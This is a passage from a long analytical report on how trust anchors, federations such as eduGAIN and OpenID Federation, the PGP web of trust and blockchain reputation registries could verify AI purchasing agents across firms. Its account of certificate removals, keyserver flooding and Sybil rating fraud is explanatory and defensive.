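From November 12, new Entrust certificates no longer worked in Chrome, the world's most popular browser, which made them useless to most websites. Entrust's keys, rules and staff had not changed, and its signatures were still mathematically sound. A few months later, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. Entrust was the trust anchor by the standard definition because it held the root key, but Google controlled Chrome's list of trusted roots and so decided whether anyone would rely on that key.

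The next year, Google did the same to two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, which it named in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. The Chrome Root Program gave notice on May 30 in *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025). Google judges an authority by whether it gives Chrome's users more value than risk, and it had lost confidence in the reliability of both.

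Other removals are closer to maintenance. On July 1, 2026, Chrome dropped three DigiCert roots because Google wants roots that certify websites to do nothing else. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* that certificates issued before that date would work until they expired, and that certificates for signing software were unaffected because they do not depend on browsers. Mozilla removed or restricted roots in April for similar reasons, including age and the separation of uses (Wilson, 2026, *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*). Occasionally an authority gives up a root itself, as when Google removed a Symantec root after Symantec decided to stop following the industry's common rules (Sleevi, 2015, *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*).

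A company can override Chrome's list of trusted roots on its own machines. When Google dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, firms could still use certificates from those two authorities internally by installing the roots themselves, according to CyberInsider's *Google to drop trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates in Chrome*. Google therefore controls only the default, but that still gives it a lot of power, because most organizations never change the default and a website cannot ask all its visitors to install a root.

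If a shared list for agents emerges, it will probably come with the software that receives their calls, such as a gateway from a cloud provider or a payment network's toolkit. AP2's list of trusted agent providers is a small example. A regulator or consortium that appoints a root for agents should therefore establish who will ship the list and on what terms that party may remove an entry, because otherwise the software vendors will decide.

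GLEIF disciplines the issuers below it more formally. It must qualify them before they can issue vLEIs, and it can withdraw that qualification. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) provides a grace period in which an issuer's customers can sign up with another issuer. Chrome's cutoff date for Entrust had the same aim of removing the issuer without stranding its customers.

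GLEIF answers to a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions and to the Swiss supervisor of foundations. A supplier with a grievance against GLEIF therefore has a public body to turn to, which it would not have against Google. But neither overseer controls the software that suppliers and carriers run. Google could cut off Entrust for most of the web with a browser update. If GLEIF performed as badly as Entrust, each relying party would have to remove GLEIF's key itself or wait for a software vendor to do it.

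### The case for one root

A shared hierarchy lets someone raise standards for everybody at once. In 2025 browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029. A hundred firms with a separate agreement between each pair, 4,950 in all, could not have done that. The German manufacturer, the supplier in Singapore and the US carrier would also all read the same rules.

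A single root also gives people one place to complain. Root programs post their decisions and incidents in public forums, where outside researchers report mistakes that the authorities have missed. In GLEIF's system, anyone can challenge an LEI record that looks wrong. If three firms each relied on a different body, the carrier might spend days finding out which body had certified the company that refuses to pay its freight bill.

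The web, however, has many roots, overseen by a few organizations that keep lists of trusted ones. It therefore shows that one rulebook can work at great scale, but not that a single root can. GLEIF's system does have a single root, but it has only nine issuers and an unknown number of users.

### The objections and how well the replies hold up

One root is a single point of failure because it can go offline or lose its key. Hood addresses the first problem. If GLEIF's registry is unreachable, the check returns "indeterminate", and the receiver may use stored data no older than a limit it has stated. The receiver must not count the result as valid, and it must record the decision if it accepts the agent anyway. This keeps trade going through a short outage, but the stored data could be out of date when accuracy matters most.

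GLEIF's system limits the damage from a stolen key with a technique called pre-rotation. Each holder commits in advance to its next key without revealing it, so a thief who has only the current key cannot permanently take over the identifier. The root's owner can switch to the next key and keep the same identifier. A web root has no next key committed in advance, so browser makers have to replace the root on their lists. Pre-rotation does not help if the thief also gets the next key, or if the root's own staff misuse its keys.

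Capture is harder to fix, because GLEIF has to police the companies that fund it. Its fee revenue, $18.6 million in 2025, comes from the LEI issuers, which pay a fixed amount for each code. European issuers paid $15.0 million of it, and four of them paid almost half of that, or about 40% of the total. Some LEI issuers also have ties to vLEI issuers. Global vLEI, for example, belongs to the same group as the LEI issuer NordLEI, according to NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity following rebrand*. The committee of regulators is a real safeguard, and nothing here shows that GLEIF has gone easy on anyone. But GLEIF made a small operating loss last year, so losing one of the four would noticeably affect its finances.

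The list keepers have interests too. Google judges certificate authorities while running one of its own. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* describes how Google proposed removing every root after seven years, then extended the limit to 15 after feedback from the authorities and a study of public certificate data. This may have been a sensible correction, since old devices are slow to accept new roots. Although Google published both limits, an outsider can't easily rule out lobbying as the reason for the change.

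The web's best-known weakness is that any authority can vouch for any name. Even if the manufacturer buys its certificates from a careful German authority, a careless one on another continent can issue a valid certificate for the manufacturer's domain. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued one for Google's domain. The system is only as secure as its least secure issuer, so adding roots to avoid depending on a single one makes the problem worse. GLEIF's system has a milder version of this problem. A company may choose any of the nine issuers, so a mistake by any of them could attach an impostor's key to the manufacturer's LEI.

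Name constraints are the most direct response. A root, or the list keeper, can mark an issuer's key as valid only for certain names, and the receiver's software then rejects certificates it signs for any other name. Browsers accept some government-run roots only for names under the country's own domain. Similarly, the manufacturer's issuer could have a key valid only for names ending in manufacturer.example. The manufacturer could then certify a new agent every minute, and a thief who stole the issuing key could impersonate only the manufacturer's agents.

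This is close to the rule that Nguyen and Husain tested in their federation. Constraints work only if every receiver's software enforces them, and Reddy and Wallace described software that ignored such limits. Constraints also don't limit the commercial authorities, which serve customers everywhere and so need to be able to sign for any name. To limit these, domain owners can publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for them. But the authorities check that record and browsers don't, so it prevents honest mistakes but doesn't stop an intruder who controls an authority.

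Certificate Transparency covers this gap by making false certificates detectable. The manufacturer can find one in the logs, report it and show the list keepers who signed it. Entrust's case shows how useful this record is for disciplining authorities, but it protects an individual order much less well. The logs may take up to a day to publish an entry, somebody at the manufacturer has to be watching, and a false purchasing agent could order the bearings and book the air freight within a minute. Where agents trade at that speed, a constraint that makes the supplier reject the false certificate at once is more useful than a log that reveals it later.

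## How a federation works and how far it has scaled

Name constraints restrict an issuer to its own names, but in a hierarchy a top-level authority has to impose them. In a federation, the German and Singaporean industry bodies would each vouch for their own members and agree to accept each other's. They can set up that agreement in several ways, which differ in how much work each new partner adds and whose key the supplier relies on.

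### Direct exchange, bridge and operator

In the simplest federation, two firms exchange keys. Microsoft's *External JWKS federation for cross-org agent identity* (2026), a design proposal for its agent governance toolkit, starts from nearly the same case as the bearings order. A procurement agent negotiates with another firm's sales agent, and neither firm has the other's agents in its registry. Each firm would publish its keys on its own website, and the supplier's software would fetch them only from addresses on a list of accepted partners. Microsoft expects a first fetch to take 50 to 150 milliseconds. The software would then keep the keys for five minutes, so later calls in that time would add almost no delay.

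The list limits this design because somebody at the supplier has to add every partner, so most of the pairwise work remains. The proposal includes two looser settings, which let the supplier either accept any domain on first contact and check later calls against the keys it saw then, or accept any agent whose keys match its domain. A fraudster who registers manufacturer-orders.example would be accepted under either. Microsoft keeps the list as the default and recommends the first setting only for development and low-stakes dealings, and the second only for places like public agent marketplaces.

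A bridge connects authorities that already have members of their own. The bridge signs a credential for each authority's key, and each authority signs one for the bridge's key. The supplier keeps its Singaporean authority's key as its anchor and installs nothing new. When the manufacturer's agent calls, the supplier's software follows a chain of credentials from that key to the bridge, then to the German authority, and then to the manufacturer. The US government has run a bridge for more than twenty years to link the credential systems of its agencies and outside partners. Twenty authorities would need 20 links to a bridge instead of 190 with each other. However, each authority depends on how carefully the bridge admits the others, and the software has to search for a path that may run through several organizations.

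An operator mediates more directly. It admits members under common rules and signs a statement about each one, and all the members install the operator's key. Every chain ends at one key, as in a hierarchy, but the operator doesn't have a root's authority over its members. A root authorizes the issuers below it, which exist to issue on its behalf. The German industry body would exist without the federation and would decide for itself which firms to admit. It could also leave and take them with it, or belong to a second federation at the same time. A software vendor can also act as the operator. When both firms use Entra, Microsoft's identity service, Microsoft recommends connecting through Entra, which in effect makes Microsoft the operator.

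### How the supplier builds a chain

*OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a technical standard for federations with an operator. The OpenID Foundation approved it as final in February 2026. It is designed mainly for logins and has no category for AI agents, but other protocols can use its mechanisms and define new categories. Suppose a trade federation adopts it for the bearings business. An operator sits at the top, the German and Singaporean industry bodies are its members, and the manufacturer and the supplier each belong to the body in their own country.

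Every participant publishes a signed file about itself, called an entity configuration, at a fixed path under its own web address. The purchasing agent's file contains its public keys, the kinds of access it wants, an expiry time and the name of the party directly above it, the manufacturer. The agent signs this file with its own key, so the file does not by itself prove who the agent belongs to.

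That proof comes from subordinate statements, in which each party vouches for the one directly below it. The manufacturer signs a statement that lists the agent's keys, the German body signs one about the manufacturer, and the operator signs one about the German body. A statement can also impose limits on everyone further down, such as how many levels may follow or which names they may use. A web root can place the same kind of name constraints on an issuer.

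When the agent calls, the supplier's software collects the statements from the bottom up. Jones (2026), in *OpenID Federation Overview*, describes the loop. The software reads the agent's file to find out who is above it, fetches that party's own file to learn where it publishes its statements, and then fetches its statement about the agent. It repeats these steps one level up until it reaches a party whose key it already holds. In this case it ends up with five statements:

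1. the agent's file about itself
2. the manufacturer's statement about the agent
3. the German body's statement about the manufacturer
4. the operator's statement about the German body
5. the operator's file about itself

The issuer of each statement must be the subject of the next, which must also contain the key that signed the earlier one. At the top of the chain, the software compares the operator's key with the copy in its own trust store. The supplier has to get that copy through a separate secure channel, and Hedberg and colleagues leave each federation to arrange one. They avoid relying on web certificates for these signing keys because systems trust different certificate authorities and some trusted certificates have turned out to be compromised.

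Collecting the chain takes seven downloads. If each took as long as Microsoft's estimate for a first fetch, the supplier would wait between a third of a second and a second. The agent can avoid this wait by attaching the whole chain to its request, which also gives the supplier the newest version of each statement. Or the supplier can ask a service called a resolver to collect and check the chain, but then it has to trust the resolver's answer.

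Next, the software applies the federation's policy. Suppose the operator lets purchasing agents ask for permission to request quotes, place orders and track shipments, while the German body allows only quotes and orders. The software then allows only quotes and orders. If the agent's file also asks for permission to issue refunds, the software removes that request and continues. For other rules, a mismatch invalidates the chain, as when the operator accepts two signing methods and the German body requires a third. A lower authority can tighten the rules from above but cannot loosen them, which protects the supplier. It also means that one careless change by the German body could shut out all of its members at once.

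The supplier may want to know more about the manufacturer than its membership. For this, the standard has trust marks, which are signed statements that a participant meets specific requirements, such as passing a security audit. The operator's file lists the issuers the operator accepts for each mark. Without this list, the manufacturer could get its audit mark from anyone willing to issue one.

Each statement has an expiry time, and the chain expires as soon as any statement in it does. In a sample statement in the standard, a Norwegian federation vouches for a university for one week. If the supplier opens an account for the agent based on the chain, the account must not outlast it. Before dealing with the supplier, the agent checks the supplier's chain in the same way.

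At the end, the supplier knows that the agent belongs to the manufacturer and that the manufacturer is a current member of the federation. Hedberg and colleagues call the wider kind of trust that comes from a good record "largely beyond the scope" of the standard. The permissions are also broad categories, so the €50,000 limit still belongs in a mandate, which the supplier has to check separately.

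### When the two firms share no anchor

Now suppose the Singaporean body never joined the federation, and the supplier holds only that body's key. The supplier's software follows the chain from the agent to the manufacturer, the German body and the operator, and finds no key that matches. The request fails even if every signature is valid. The standard defines error codes for the refusal but no procedure for going ahead anyway.

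The supplier could install the operator's key in a minute, but it would then be accepting the operator's judgment about every member. The manufacturer could instead join a federation that the supplier already belongs to. Jones, one of the standard's editors, sees no drawback to belonging to several, and the agent's file can name more than one party above it. The Singaporean body could also join the operator's federation, because an anchor in one federation can be an ordinary member of another. That would solve the problem for all the Singaporean body's members. People with the authority to do so would have to approve any of these options, so none of them helps an agent that has to buy bearings right away.

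### What eduGAIN shows about scale

Universities faced this problem long before companies with agents did. A researcher at Umeå University in Sweden may need to use a wiki run by LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory in the United States. The wiki sends her to her university's login page, and the university confirms that she is one of its people. Umeå and LIGO don't need an agreement with each other, because the university belongs to SWAMID, the Swedish federation, and SWAMID belongs to eduGAIN, which links national federations. Hedberg and colleagues use this login as the worked example in their standard. The university vouches for its own people, as the manufacturer does, and the wiki is in the supplier's position.

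GÉANT, the association of Europe's national research networks, operates eduGAIN. *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues, 2026) describes eduGAIN's members as autonomous federations that each sign a declaration and follow a common policy and technical profile. Each federation registers its own universities and services and sends eduGAIN a file that describes them. eduGAIN checks the files, merges them and publishes the result. Its entry for the Australian federation shows the federation's signed declaration, policy, written registration practice and a file valid from October 30 to November 6, 2025. Members can keep using the last file until it expires, so a short failure at eduGAIN need not stop logins.

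*eduGAIN Update* (Vaghetti, 2025) counted 83 federations and 10,062 registered entries on December 3, 2025. Of the entries, 6,184 were identity providers, mostly universities, and 3,898 were services. These add up to 20 more than the total, presumably because some entries act as both. A year earlier, *eduGAIN OID Federation Pilot* (van Dijk and Vaghetti, 2024) counted 78 federations and 9,552 entries, so the number of entries grew by about 5%.

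Without a federation, each service would have to make its own arrangement with each university:

6,184 × 3,898 ≈ 24.1 million pairs

Even if only the national federations made agreements with each other, they would need 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 of them. eduGAIN instead uses one registration for each entry and 83 declarations. The 24.1 million figure exaggerates the saving, since most of those pairs would never interact. A theology college, for example, has little use for a telescope archive. But with a federation, nobody has to know in advance which pairs will interact. This matters for agents that look for new suppliers, because their pairings are also hard to predict.

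The gain is largest for newcomers. Togo's federation joined in 2025 and had 11 identity providers and one service that October. With one declaration, those 11 institutions gained a route to thousands of services abroad. Federations from Burkina Faso, Ghana, Malawi and Tanzania also joined that year, after eduGAIN had run training in the region. The November steering minutes of eduGAIN (2025) list applicants from Nigeria, Botswana, Mali and Mozambique. Each federation must be assessed, so the number of entries can grow much faster than the number of federations.

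Volume does not seem to be an obstacle either. GÉANT runs a second federation, eduroam, which lets students use the Wi-Fi at other universities with their home password. Kremers and colleagues put its cross-border logins at 1.55 billion in 2025, or about 49 per second. That is far more than any agent identity system has yet handled, though these logins only check people with existing accounts, and a network of trading agents might need many more checks.

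### What scaled less well

Joining eduGAIN lets a service check a login, but it doesn't oblige the university to tell the service anything useful about the person. Kremers and colleagues describe getting universities to release such details as one of the biggest barriers services face. One remedy is a common label for research services, which signals to universities that they can safely send a name and an email address. By the end of 2025, about a third of identity providers (2,125 of 6,202) supported it. A trade federation would probably have the same problem. The manufacturer could join, pass every check and still decline to show the supplier a mandate or any evidence of what its agent is running.

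The information that members publish about themselves is also uneven. In October 2025, GÉANT's *eduGAIN Quality Analysis Report* checked every entry for a security contact (an address to write to when an account is misused) and every service for a privacy statement as well. It found both for 56.3% of services. Only 35.0% of identity providers had a security contact, although a service that spots a stolen account needs to reach the identity provider. These rates differ greatly between federations.

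| Federation | Services | With privacy statement and security contact | Identity providers | With security contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (InCommon) | 1,853 | 100% | 580 | 100% |
| Germany (DFN-AAI) | 183 | 76.5% | 370 | 98.1% |
| France | 125 | 16.0% | 320 | 25.0% |
| United Kingdom | 780 | 1.5% | 694 | 8.8% |
| Singapore | 0 | – | 14 | 7.1% |
| All of eduGAIN | 3,852 | 56.3% | 6,194 | 35.0% |

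InCommon accounts for most of the good result. Without it, the share of services with both a privacy statement and a security contact falls from 56.3% to 15.8%, and the share of identity providers with a security contact falls to 28.3%. InCommon requires its members to provide both items, and the UK federation evidently does not. Every InCommon service lists a privacy statement, but the check could not open 16% of the links.

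A receiver in a federation relies on the standards of whichever authority registered the other party. If a carrier dealt with one agent whose operator registered in Germany and another whose operator registered in Singapore, both trust chains would end at the same anchor, so the carrier could easily assume that both operators had met the same conditions.

eduGAIN has more influence over the federations than over the organizations below them. When it told federations to name a security contact by the end of 2025 or face suspension, the number that had done so rose from 65 in early December to 81 of 83. Kremers and colleagues report that the work that would let eduGAIN filter out individual entries that fall short is unfinished. They measured progress on the full set of baseline requirements at 31.86%, up from 20.1%, and the goal for the end of the project is only 40%.

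OpenID Federation could make such requirements enforceable. If an operator marks a piece of information as essential, any chain for a member that lacks it fails. But if eduGAIN did that for security contacts, more than half of its entries would stop working, which would hurt students and researchers. A new federation for agents can require a contact address and a mandate format from the start, which is much easier than adding these requirements after 10,000 organizations have joined.

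Some users of eduGAIN have built stricter checks on top of it. Europe's supercomputing centers wanted more certainty about who was using their machines. GÉANT runs a service called MyAccessID that accepts logins from eduGAIN and national identity schemes, checks users' passports and requires a second login factor. Kremers and colleagues report that it has almost 19,000 registered users. A group of freight carriers could similarly give quotes to anyone in a broad trade federation but require stronger evidence before an agent books an aircraft hold.

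### How much use the new standard has had

eduGAIN reached its scale with SAML, a login standard from the 2000s, and its members learn about each other from the merged file. Jones calls distributing one huge file every night "brittle and not scalable", though he grants that it works in production. The file has worked with 10,000 entries that rarely change, but it would not work with an entry for every short-lived agent. Van Dijk and Vaghetti add that SAML has seen no new development in five years and does not support mobile apps.

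eduGAIN started a pilot of OpenID Federation at the end of July 2025, some months later than planned. In the design that van Dijk and Vaghetti presented, eduGAIN is the anchor, the national federations are the middle level, and universities and services are at the bottom. Only an entry with an eduGAIN trust mark could be part of a chain, so the mark would do the filtering that eduGAIN lacks today. By the end of 2025, 12 federations were taking part and six of them had registered anchors of their own.

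Different companies' software seems to work together. The OpenID Foundation's *Nine countries prove OpenID Federation interoperability* (2026) describes a test in Amsterdam on February 13, where twelve specialists from nine countries connected nine implementations in one test federation. The test is good evidence that the standard is clear enough to implement, but little evidence of how it behaves with thousands of members and careless administrators.

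Van Dijk and Vaghetti cite Italy's national login systems, SPID and the electronic identity card, as an example of production use. The state decides which public and private services may ask citizens to log in. Tens of millions of Italians have an identity in these systems, so Italy is a far larger setting than the eduGAIN pilot. But SPID also supports SAML, so the number of users does not show how many logins depend on an OpenID Federation chain.

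The security of the final text also needs more work. In 2024, researchers at the University of Stuttgart examined a late draft and found a vulnerability that also affected related login standards. In February 2026 Jones said that the foundation planned an analysis of the final version, costing about $72,000, and was looking for sponsors. A consortium that wanted to build agent trade on the standard could reasonably pay for that analysis first.

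### Whether agents fit the model

One objection is that federations suit institutions that hardly change. Universities last for centuries, and eduGAIN gained 103 services in a year. By contrast, Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools for agents that developers published in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A purchasing agent may exist for only minutes, so a federation that takes weeks to assess an applicant couldn't assess it in time. Federations also seem to require everyone to agree to the rules beforehand, whereas a purchasing agent is appealing because it can find a supplier nobody at the company has heard of.

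The first half of the objection is weaker than it looks, because eduGAIN already handles millions of people who come and go. It registers each university rather than each person, and the university vouches for whoever is currently enrolled. A trade federation could likewise register each manufacturer once and let it vouch for its own agents. With OpenID Federation, the manufacturer can sign a statement about each new agent and set the statement to expire after an hour. The supplier needs no advance notice, because the standard lets a client identify itself by its web address in its first request and prove its other details with the trust chain.

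The standard requires anyone who vouches for others to offer a list of them, so a competitor might count the manufacturer's agents, just as it could with entries in a public log. The manufacturer could restrict access to the list, which the standard allows. It could also register a single purchasing service and keep the individual agents' keys behind it, but the supplier would then have less information when one agent misbehaves.

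The second half, about prior agreement, is harder to answer. With a federation, each firm makes an agreement with its federation instead of with every other firm, and the federations then make agreements among themselves. This worked for universities because many countries had a publicly funded research network with the staff and the motive to run a federation. The bearings trade has nothing equivalent. Chambers of commerce, industry associations and GLEIF's issuers all know some of the firms, but none of them has a mandate from the rest of the trade to run a federation. The supplier's best customers would probably join long before the unknown buyer whom federation is supposed to help most.

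Some vendors are trying to reduce the preparation instead. In 2026 the OpenID Foundation invited them to show that one company's agent could use another company's tools through the Model Context Protocol. The agent's software identifies itself by a web address where its description is published, so nobody has to register it. It then exchanges its own company's token for one from the other company, the technique that South described. Vendors had until October 16 to show one working test with a partner, and the foundation planned to present the results at a conference in Las Vegas in December.

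This would save the US carrier from setting up an account for every agent, and the user from logging in again. However, the carrier still has to agree to accept the company that signed the first token. The test therefore covers the routine part of the problem, where two companies know each other and have many agents between them.

### Federated directories

An agent looking for a new supplier needs a directory as well as a way to check identities. In *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, Xu (2026) argues that private directories work inside one platform but do not scale across organizations. Xu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute in Beijing. The proposed system, OpenAgenet, would list agents, tools and other resources from many operators under shared rules.

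The supplier would first register its sales agent with a Registrar, which checks that the supplier controls the agent's key, helps the supplier describe what the agent does and issues a credential. A service called Root then checks the credential, the description and the Registrar's authority, and publishes a signed package for that version of the agent. Search services called Discovery nodes copy the packages and answer queries with signed results. The manufacturer's agent asks a Discovery node for bearing suppliers, verifies the signatures and sends the sales agent a signed request. The request includes the time, the intended recipient and a fingerprint of the message, so nobody can alter it, redirect it or send it twice.

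Xu's design spreads authority more widely than a single registry would. A committee decides who may run a Registrar or a Discovery node and records its decisions on a blockchain. Root only enforces those decisions. Each Discovery node may list agents only in the fields the committee has approved, so one that covers manufacturing cannot list medical agents. If the supplier sells its sales agent to another company, the current owner has to sign the transfer, which prevents a stranger from taking over the entry.

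This handles changing agents better than a plain list of addresses because each entry has a version and a current status. But every new version has to go through a Registrar and Root. That works for a sales agent that stays online for a year but is too slow for a purchasing agent that exists for one order. The process also involves a third party in each change, which GLEIF's contributors wanted to avoid. The Registrar's credential does not prove that a legal company stands behind the agent unless that Registrar's policy includes such a check, so the manufacturer would need to read the policy or look for an LEI before paying an invoice.

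Microsoft suggests giving the directory less power. An optional registry would list the participating firms, while each firm would prove its identity through its own domain. A corrupt registry could hide the supplier from search results or promote its competitors, but it could not impersonate the supplier, since it would not hold the supplier's keys. The drawback is that the manufacturer learns only that the agent belongs to a certain domain, and no Registrar or Root has reviewed the agent first.

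OpenAgenet is also less federated than it sounds. Xu has built a prototype and opened a public pilot. Many organizations can play the various roles in it, but each trust domain has one Root. Xu leaves the rules for connecting one domain to another to later specifications. If Germany and Singapore each set up a domain, the manufacturer's agent could search its own domain but would have no way to verify the supplier. One domain would have to accept the other's Root, or the two would need a bridge or an operator above them.

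## How a web of trust works and where it breaks

A web of trust has no Root or operator, so each firm decides for itself how much weight to give other firms' vouching. Users of encrypted email built such a web and relied on it for more than twenty years, which is the longest test the design has had.

### How PGP counts signatures

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. The OpenPGP standard grew out of it, and GnuPG is free software that implements the standard. A PGP user makes a key pair, attaches a name and an email address to the public key, and asks acquaintances to sign it. By signing, they confirm that the key belongs to that person. Users then upload their signed public keys to key servers, where strangers can find them.

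Suppose Dana, a clerk at the US carrier, receives a signed email from Jonas, who buys bearings for the German manufacturer. They have never met. Dana has checked and signed the keys of Mei at the supplier, Tom at a freight forwarder and Lena at a customs broker. She has also set her software to trust Lena fully and Mei and Tom partially, based on how carefully she thinks each of them checks identities. According to the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust*, the software by default accepts a key signed by one fully trusted person or three partially trusted ones. Only Mei and Tom have signed Jonas's key, so the software does not accept it. It would if Lena signed too.

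Dana's software ignores signatures from people she has never rated, even if five hundred of them sign Jonas's key. If it does accept his key, it still counts his signatures on other keys only after Dana decides how careful he is. GnuPG also ignores any chain of more than five steps. Each user's trust anchor is their own key, so Dana's software may accept a key that her colleague's software rejects.

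### What happened in use

*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a copy of the key servers from December 2009. It held 2,725,504 keys, but only 325,410 valid ones had ever signed another key or received a signature. Within that group, the largest set in which every key could reach every other through a chain of signatures had about 45,000 members, or 1.6% of all published keys. Only the owners of those keys got much benefit from the web. The percentage is somewhat unfair to PGP, because people had abandoned many of the published keys and the servers don't record keys that users exchanged privately.

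Even inside this core, the average distance from one key to the others was between four and seven steps, and GnuPG follows chains of at most five. Most core keys had signatures from only one or two others, so the rule that accepts a key with three partly trusted signers could rarely help. A stranger usually had to find a single chain of signers whom he trusted fully.

Organizations filled some of the gaps. The German publisher Heise, the volunteer-run authority CAcert and the association behind Germany's research network had together signed about 4,200 keys in the core. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from one of these authorities because it would immediately connect them to the whole core. Although PGP has no appointed issuers, people who wanted strangers to accept their keys did best by getting them signed by one of these authorities.

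The key servers caused the worst failure. They accepted signatures from anyone on any key, copied everything to one another and never deleted anything. According to Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019), an unknown attacker used this against two well-known OpenPGP developers in late June 2019. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor, one of the two, counted about 55,000 false signatures on his key. They probably deceived nobody, since nobody had assigned any trust to the signers, but they made the key too big to use. GnuPG could no longer import it from the servers in the usual way. On a machine that already had the key, verifying one piece of software that Gillmor had signed took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

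On July 9, GnuPG's lead developer announced in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* (Koch, 2019) that the program would now ignore all signatures by other people on keys that came from a key server. Users could restore the old behavior with a line in a settings file. In his note on the code change, which appears in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)* (2019), Koch conceded that key servers were no longer any use for building the web of trust. LWN (2019), a Linux news site, carried a reminder that two years earlier he had called the web of trust inherently broken, because only geeks could understand it, it exposed who had met whom, and it did not scale.

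The replacement server Gillmor recommends does not distribute third-party signatures. It shows a name and email address only after the owner of the address has confirmed them with the server's operators. A certificate authority does something similar for a domain, so an operator now does the job the signatures were supposed to do.

A smaller web survives among the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to the *Kernel developer PGP keyring* page, they accept a new key only if someone already in their collection has signed it, so every key traces back to the head maintainer, Linus Torvalds. This works because the group is small and has a root. The group's sponsors still want something stronger. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes the XZ attack, in which an attacker using an invented identity spent two years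 earning a maintainer's post on a popular Linux utility and nearly used it to spread malware. In October 2026, *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery) presented a way for kernel developers to prove that they are real people without giving up their privacy.

### Identifiers that anyone can create

Most projects that offer agents an identity without a central authority start from the decentralized identifier (DID), a name that its holder creates instead of applying for. Looking up a DID returns a short document with the holder's public keys and the addresses where the holder can be reached. A second standard, the verifiable credential, is a common format for signed statements about a DID's holder.

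The manufacturer could make a DID for itself and one for each purchasing agent in seconds, without anyone's permission. An impostor could do the same, so the supplier has little reason to trust a DID, or a bare key, without a credential from an issuer it already trusts. Reid and colleagues consider the standards mature but find no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. They would model one on Let's Encrypt, which made web certificates free and automatic, but they see no single party with the standing or the money to build an equivalent. They suggest a standards body could do it with government funding, but none has taken it on.

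In March 2026 Vouched, a company that verifies people's identities, donated a specification for AI agents to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. The specification is now named KYA-OS, for "Know Your Agent". The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) sets out three levels of conformance. Firms can reach the first with the login tokens they already use, so the trust anchor at that level is still an identity provider. The second requires DIDs and puts each delegation into a credential that the principal can revoke. The third adds audit records and management of each agent from creation to retirement.

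According to the foundation, KYA-OS lets firms verify each other's agents without prior coordination. Firms can check signatures this way, but they still have to decide whose signatures to accept. In the foundation's demonstrations, an agent buys something for a consumer and the shop can see who the human buyer is. Someone must first have checked that person's identity, which is the service Vouched sells.

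### Public registries and reputation scores

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, also tries to record conduct. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can alter past entries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard's first months on Ethereum and two related blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

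The supplier would register its sales agent in an Identity Registry, which gives the agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. After a purchase, the customer can write a score and a label such as "uptime" into a Reputation Registry, where the next customer can read them. Anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can submit a rating, without permission or proof of purchase. A third registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on these blockchains by mid-May 2026.

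An agent's entry is also a token that its owner can sell. The scores attach to the agent's number, so a buyer would acquire the seller's good record. The receiver would have to notice the sale to know that the record was earned under a different owner.

Intermediaries soon appeared here too. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. The specification leaves outside services to calculate an overall score. One of these, Helixa, publishes its own score from 0 to 100 instead of using the registry's plain average. A supplier that relies on Helixa's score is using Helixa as its trust anchor for conduct.

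Reid and colleagues describe Project NANDA, from MIT, as early infrastructure for a registry that many institutions would run together. The registry would list each agent with signals such as accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. Its operators would be identifiable, but the signals would come from agents' reports about one another, and no operator would be accountable for the resulting score.

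### How a Sybil attack works

Suppose a fraudster wants the manufacturer's purchasing agent to pay a deposit on bearings that don't exist. He registers a sales agent and forty other identities that pose as buyers. The buyers place fake orders, report prompt delivery and rate the sales agent 100 out of 100. They also rate each other so that none looks new. The purchasing agent searches for suppliers, finds one with forty perfect ratings and pays the deposit. When no bearings arrive, the manufacturer leaves a score of zero, which lowers the average to 4,000 / 41, or 97.6. The fraudster can keep using the sales agent or switch to another that he has prepared in the same way.

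Dana's software would give the same forty identities no weight, because she has assigned no trust to any of them. The fraudster would have to fool Lena, or three people whom Dana trusts partly, and inventing more identities would not make that easier. Ulrich and colleagues thought large-scale deception in PGP unlikely for this reason. But their argument depends on a person setting the trust values by hand. A purchasing agent that has two minutes to decide on a new supplier knows nobody in the supplier's circle. If it falls back on a public average, which counts every stranger's opinion equally, the fraudster can sway the result by inventing more identities.

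Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, gives an idea of how many identities one person may hold. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's database was open to anyone and listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop, and the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script.

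The ratio does not prove an attack. The manufacturer might run 88 purchasing agents for good reasons, and many of the Moltbook accounts did nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented, roughly 12% of the total. The ratio becomes a problem when someone counts one owner's agents as independent voices. Other Moltbook users could not see that they weren't, and the public knows the ratio only because the site's security failed.

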